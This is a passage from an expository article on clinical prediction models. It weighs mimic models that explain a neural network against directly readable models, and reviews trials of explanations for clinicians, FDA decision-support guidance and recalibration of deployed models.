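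This example supports readable models more than it supports mimics. The rule learner found the asthma pattern in the recorded outcomes, without a teacher network. A mimic would probably have shown it too, if the network had learned it and the mimic was small enough to read. But if the network still makes the predictions, correcting the mimic doesn't help patients, because the network still predicts a low risk for people with asthma. If the mimic makes the predictions, it is easier to correct when it uses curves or a short rule list than when it uses 100 trees, where the effect may be spread across many splits.

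Deleting the asthma column would not be enough either. Other inputs, such as an obstructed airway, could stand in for it.

### Validation instead of explanation

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that current methods cannot reliably explain a prediction for an individual patient. They recommend rigorous validation, both where the model was developed and elsewhere, and oppose requiring explanations. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* similarly cautions that requiring explanations of black-box models currently means adding a separate model afterwards to explain them, which is the role of a mimic when the network stays in use.

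Their argument about the limits of such explanations is persuasive. Validation also finds faults that reading a model would miss, such as predicted risks that are too high at a new hospital. However, the asthma rule would have passed ordinary validation. As Caruana notes, a model gains accuracy on the test set by predicting the effects of treatment, and data from a second hospital that treated asthma in the same way would have shown the same pattern. Outcomes could have revealed the harm only in a study where the model influenced care, which would have put patients at risk.

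A hospital that uses a network without explanations therefore needs more evidence than a good AUC on old records. It should first run the network on current patients without showing doctors the predictions, then compare care with and without them, ideally in a randomised trial. It should also ask which treatments keep apparently low-risk patients safe, and whether the network could lead doctors to withhold those treatments.

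*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* sets out both sides of a further dispute, over whether accuracy should take priority over explainability. Opponents of an explainability requirement argue that choosing a less accurate tool exposes patients to avoidable harm. Supporters reply that better predictions do not automatically lead to better health, because people respond differently to an algorithm's output than to their own judgement. Experiments with clinicians are needed to test whether explanations improve that response.

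### What explanations do for clinicians

In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published a randomised trial with 457 hospital clinicians, described in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The clinicians diagnosed the causes of respiratory failure in written cases with chest X-rays. Some saw only an AI model's ratings, while others also saw heatmaps marking the parts of the X-ray the model had relied on. In some cases the researchers substituted deliberately biased models, such as one that rated pneumonia likely in anyone aged 80 or over.

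Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The next table gives their accuracy with AI, along with results from two other imaging studies:

| Task | Readers | AI without explanation | AI with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory failure, sound model | 457 clinicians | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Respiratory failure, biased model | The same clinicians | 61.7% | 63.9% |
| Brain scans | 35 neurosurgeons | 87.7% | 88.5% |
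| Melanoma | 76 dermatologists | 79.9% | 82.7% |

The biased models did far more harm than the explanations offset. Some clinicians accepted the diagnosis even when the heatmap highlighted bone density, which is a sign of age and has nothing to do with pneumonia. The explanations appeared to help by about two points, but this could be chance (95% interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better).

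The results for sound models are a little more encouraging. The brain-scan study, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, found a significant gain from the AI's predictions but no significant further gain from explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, explanations raised accuracy by 2.8 points on average. Of the 76 dermatologists, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 did not change.

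Ratings of trust or satisfaction are weaker evidence. The review that reports the brain-scan study judged only eight of its studies (15.7%) to have a low risk of bias. In the most rigorous of these, the 118 participants preferred one type of explanation to two others, but they were not experts. A clinician can also find an explanation satisfying and still follow bad advice.

None of these experiments tested a tree mimic, and a rule list may be easier to question than a heatmap. The review *Augmentation or erosion* offers the hypothesis that AI helps most when clinicians can check its output with little effort, as they can when software marks a suspicious area on a mammogram. If so, a rule list should help doctors notice a wrong blood-gas value, because they can compare it with the chart. It would help less when a rule has the wrong weight, since nobody at the bedside can easily tell whether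 the rule should add 5 or 15 points to the risk.

Before deployment, a hospital can test whether explanations help doctors judge a model's predictions. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a test in which researchers shuffled the contributions assigned to different inputs and showed the faulty explanations to doctors without warning them. If doctors are just as confident with shuffled explanations as with real ones, the explanations are not helping.

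These studies concern doctors who see one case at a time. The researchers who found the asthma rule were studying the whole model before anyone used it, and had time to ask why the rule was there. The evidence that readable models help is stronger for that kind of review than for catching errors at the bedside.

### When a mimic is the right choice

A mimic is worth deploying as the predictor when the teacher clearly outperforms tuned direct models but cannot run on the hospital's computers. The teacher may need graphics processors that the hospital lacks, or it may belong to a company that the hospital is not allowed to send patients' records to. Tabular foundation models predict from past patients' records, so a second hospital would need a copy of the first hospital's data to run the same model. To run a tree mimic, it would need only the tree's thresholds and leaf values.

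Speed alone is a weak reason to choose the mimic over the network, since a delay of a fraction of a second doesn't matter for a risk score that doctors read once a day. The mimic must also keep enough of the network's performance advantage to beat a tuned, directly fitted model. If the hospital wants a model that is readable as well as portable, the analyst has to test the shortened set of rules, because results for the full set of boosted trees don't carry over to ten rules.

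Keeping the network and using the mimic to explain it is harder to justify. If the mimic predicts as well as the network, the hospital should usually deploy the mimic, whose explanations then describe the model in use. If the mimic predicts worse, it is missing something that makes the network useful, and its explanations may be wrong for the patients who benefit most from the network. Rudin adds that this leaves staff with two models to troubleshoot instead of one.

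This arrangement can still work if the network's advantage is limited to patients the analyst can identify and the software withholds explanations for those patients. Before deployment, the analyst can also use a mimic to look for possible faults, then check for them in the network itself.

### What US guidance requires

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but the law exempts decision-support software that meets four criteria. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the current guidance on this exemption. FDA issued it on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January. It is final but not binding. In brief, exempt software must:

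1. not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from measuring equipment;
2. work from medical information, such as test results and diagnoses;
3. support a health professional's decision without directing it;
4. enable the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

For the fourth criterion, FDA recommends a plain-language account of the inputs, the method, the development data and the validation results. The software should also flag the patient's missing or unexpected values and help the clinician understand how its logic applied to that patient. These recommendations apply however complex the software is, so FDA does not require a readable model. But in one of its examples, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails the criterion, partly because clinicians cannot tell which key variables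 influenced the recommendation.

A short rule list that makes its own predictions could supply much of this information. The doctor would see which rules applied, what each added to the prediction, and which missing values the software had filled in. A mimic that explains a network would supply it less reliably, because its rules are not the basis of the recommendation when the two models disagree. FDA's recommendations for this criterion set no minimum fidelity, so the developer would have to show that the explanation holds for the patient in question. In either case, the developer must describe the data and the validation.

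Even a perfect explanation can fail to help a doctor who has no time to review it. The FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the fourth criterion, because people under time pressure are more likely to over-rely on automated suggestions. Examples of regulated software include sepsis alarms and software that predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements and is meant to guide immediate escalation of care.

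The inputs can also rule out an exemption. FDA treats hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings and repeated troponin tests over 24 hours as patterns, but generally not occasional routine vital signs. A model that uses four days of ventilator readings could therefore fail the first criterion. Fitting a mimic would not help, because its inputs would still come from those readings, even if they were flattened into columns.

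A single risk score can fail the third criterion because it is a specific output. In FDA's March 2026 town hall, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), officials said the agency does not intend to enforce device requirements when a single score is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. They also said that use in intensive care does not by itself make software a device. A 60-day risk estimate that informs a planned discussion with a family therefore has a better case for avoiding device requirements than an alarm does. Software that fails the criteria falls under FDA's oversight as a device, but it is not banned.

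### Keeping a deployed mimic up to date

In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on the lifetime management of AI software that counts as a device. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalising it is among the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. Whatever form the final guidance takes, a hospital will need to recalibrate the mimic, validate it in each new setting, and decide what to do when the teacher changes.

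Recalibration corrects risks that have become too high or too low. The usual method fits two numbers, $a$ and $b$, to recent outcomes:

$$\text{new log-odds} = a + b \times \text{old log-odds}$$

With $a = -0.6$ and $b = 1$, a risk of 0.20 becomes 0.12 and a risk of 0.50 becomes 0.35. Recalibration keeps patients in the same order as long as $b$ is positive, so it cannot repair poor ranking. With these values of $a$ and $b$, it changes only the starting value of a rule list that adds up log-odds. If the rules add up probabilities instead, the total no longer equals the corrected risk, and doctors need a table to convert one into the other.

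An analyst who uses a mimic to explain a network has to apply the same correction to both models. If the analyst shifts only the network's outputs by 0.6, a rule that withholds explanations when the two models' outputs differ by more than 0.5 will withhold them for every patient on whom the models used to agree.

Small units may need a long time to collect enough outcomes to detect a change in mortality. The Los Angeles unit had about 53 eligible children a year. If mortality fell from 20% to 12%, expected deaths would drop from about 10.6 to 6.4 a year, a difference of 1.4 standard errors. It would take about two years of data to reach two standard errors, so small units should pool their data with similar hospitals.

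At a new hospital, the analyst should first confirm that units, definitions and measurement times match those in the training data, and count how many patients fall outside its range. The analyst should then compare the original mimic, a recalibrated version and a readable model fitted to local outcomes on the same new patients. If the local model does best, the hospital has no reason to keep the mimic. The mimic can be refitted to the teacher's predictions for local patients before their outcomes are known, but this helps only if the teacher predicts well at that hospital.

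When the teacher changes, a mimic that has replaced it can stay in use until a new version predicts outcomes better. A mimic that explains a network, however, goes out of date with every update to that network, so the analyst should relabel patients, refit the mimic, repeat the fidelity checks and release both models together. Some changes in the explanation will come from refitting alone, and repeated refits can help show how much. If the teacher is a company's language model, the hospital should save its outputs, because the company may withdraw that version.

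Any refit on recent outcomes can also reproduce the asthma problem. Suppose a mimic predicts a 40% risk of death for a group of children, doctors respond with closer care, and only 20% die. The mimic appears to overestimate their risk. If the analyst recalibrates it to 20%, doctors may withdraw the care that lowered the risk. The hospital should therefore record what staff did after each prediction, and check whether treatment explains an apparent overestimate before correcting it.
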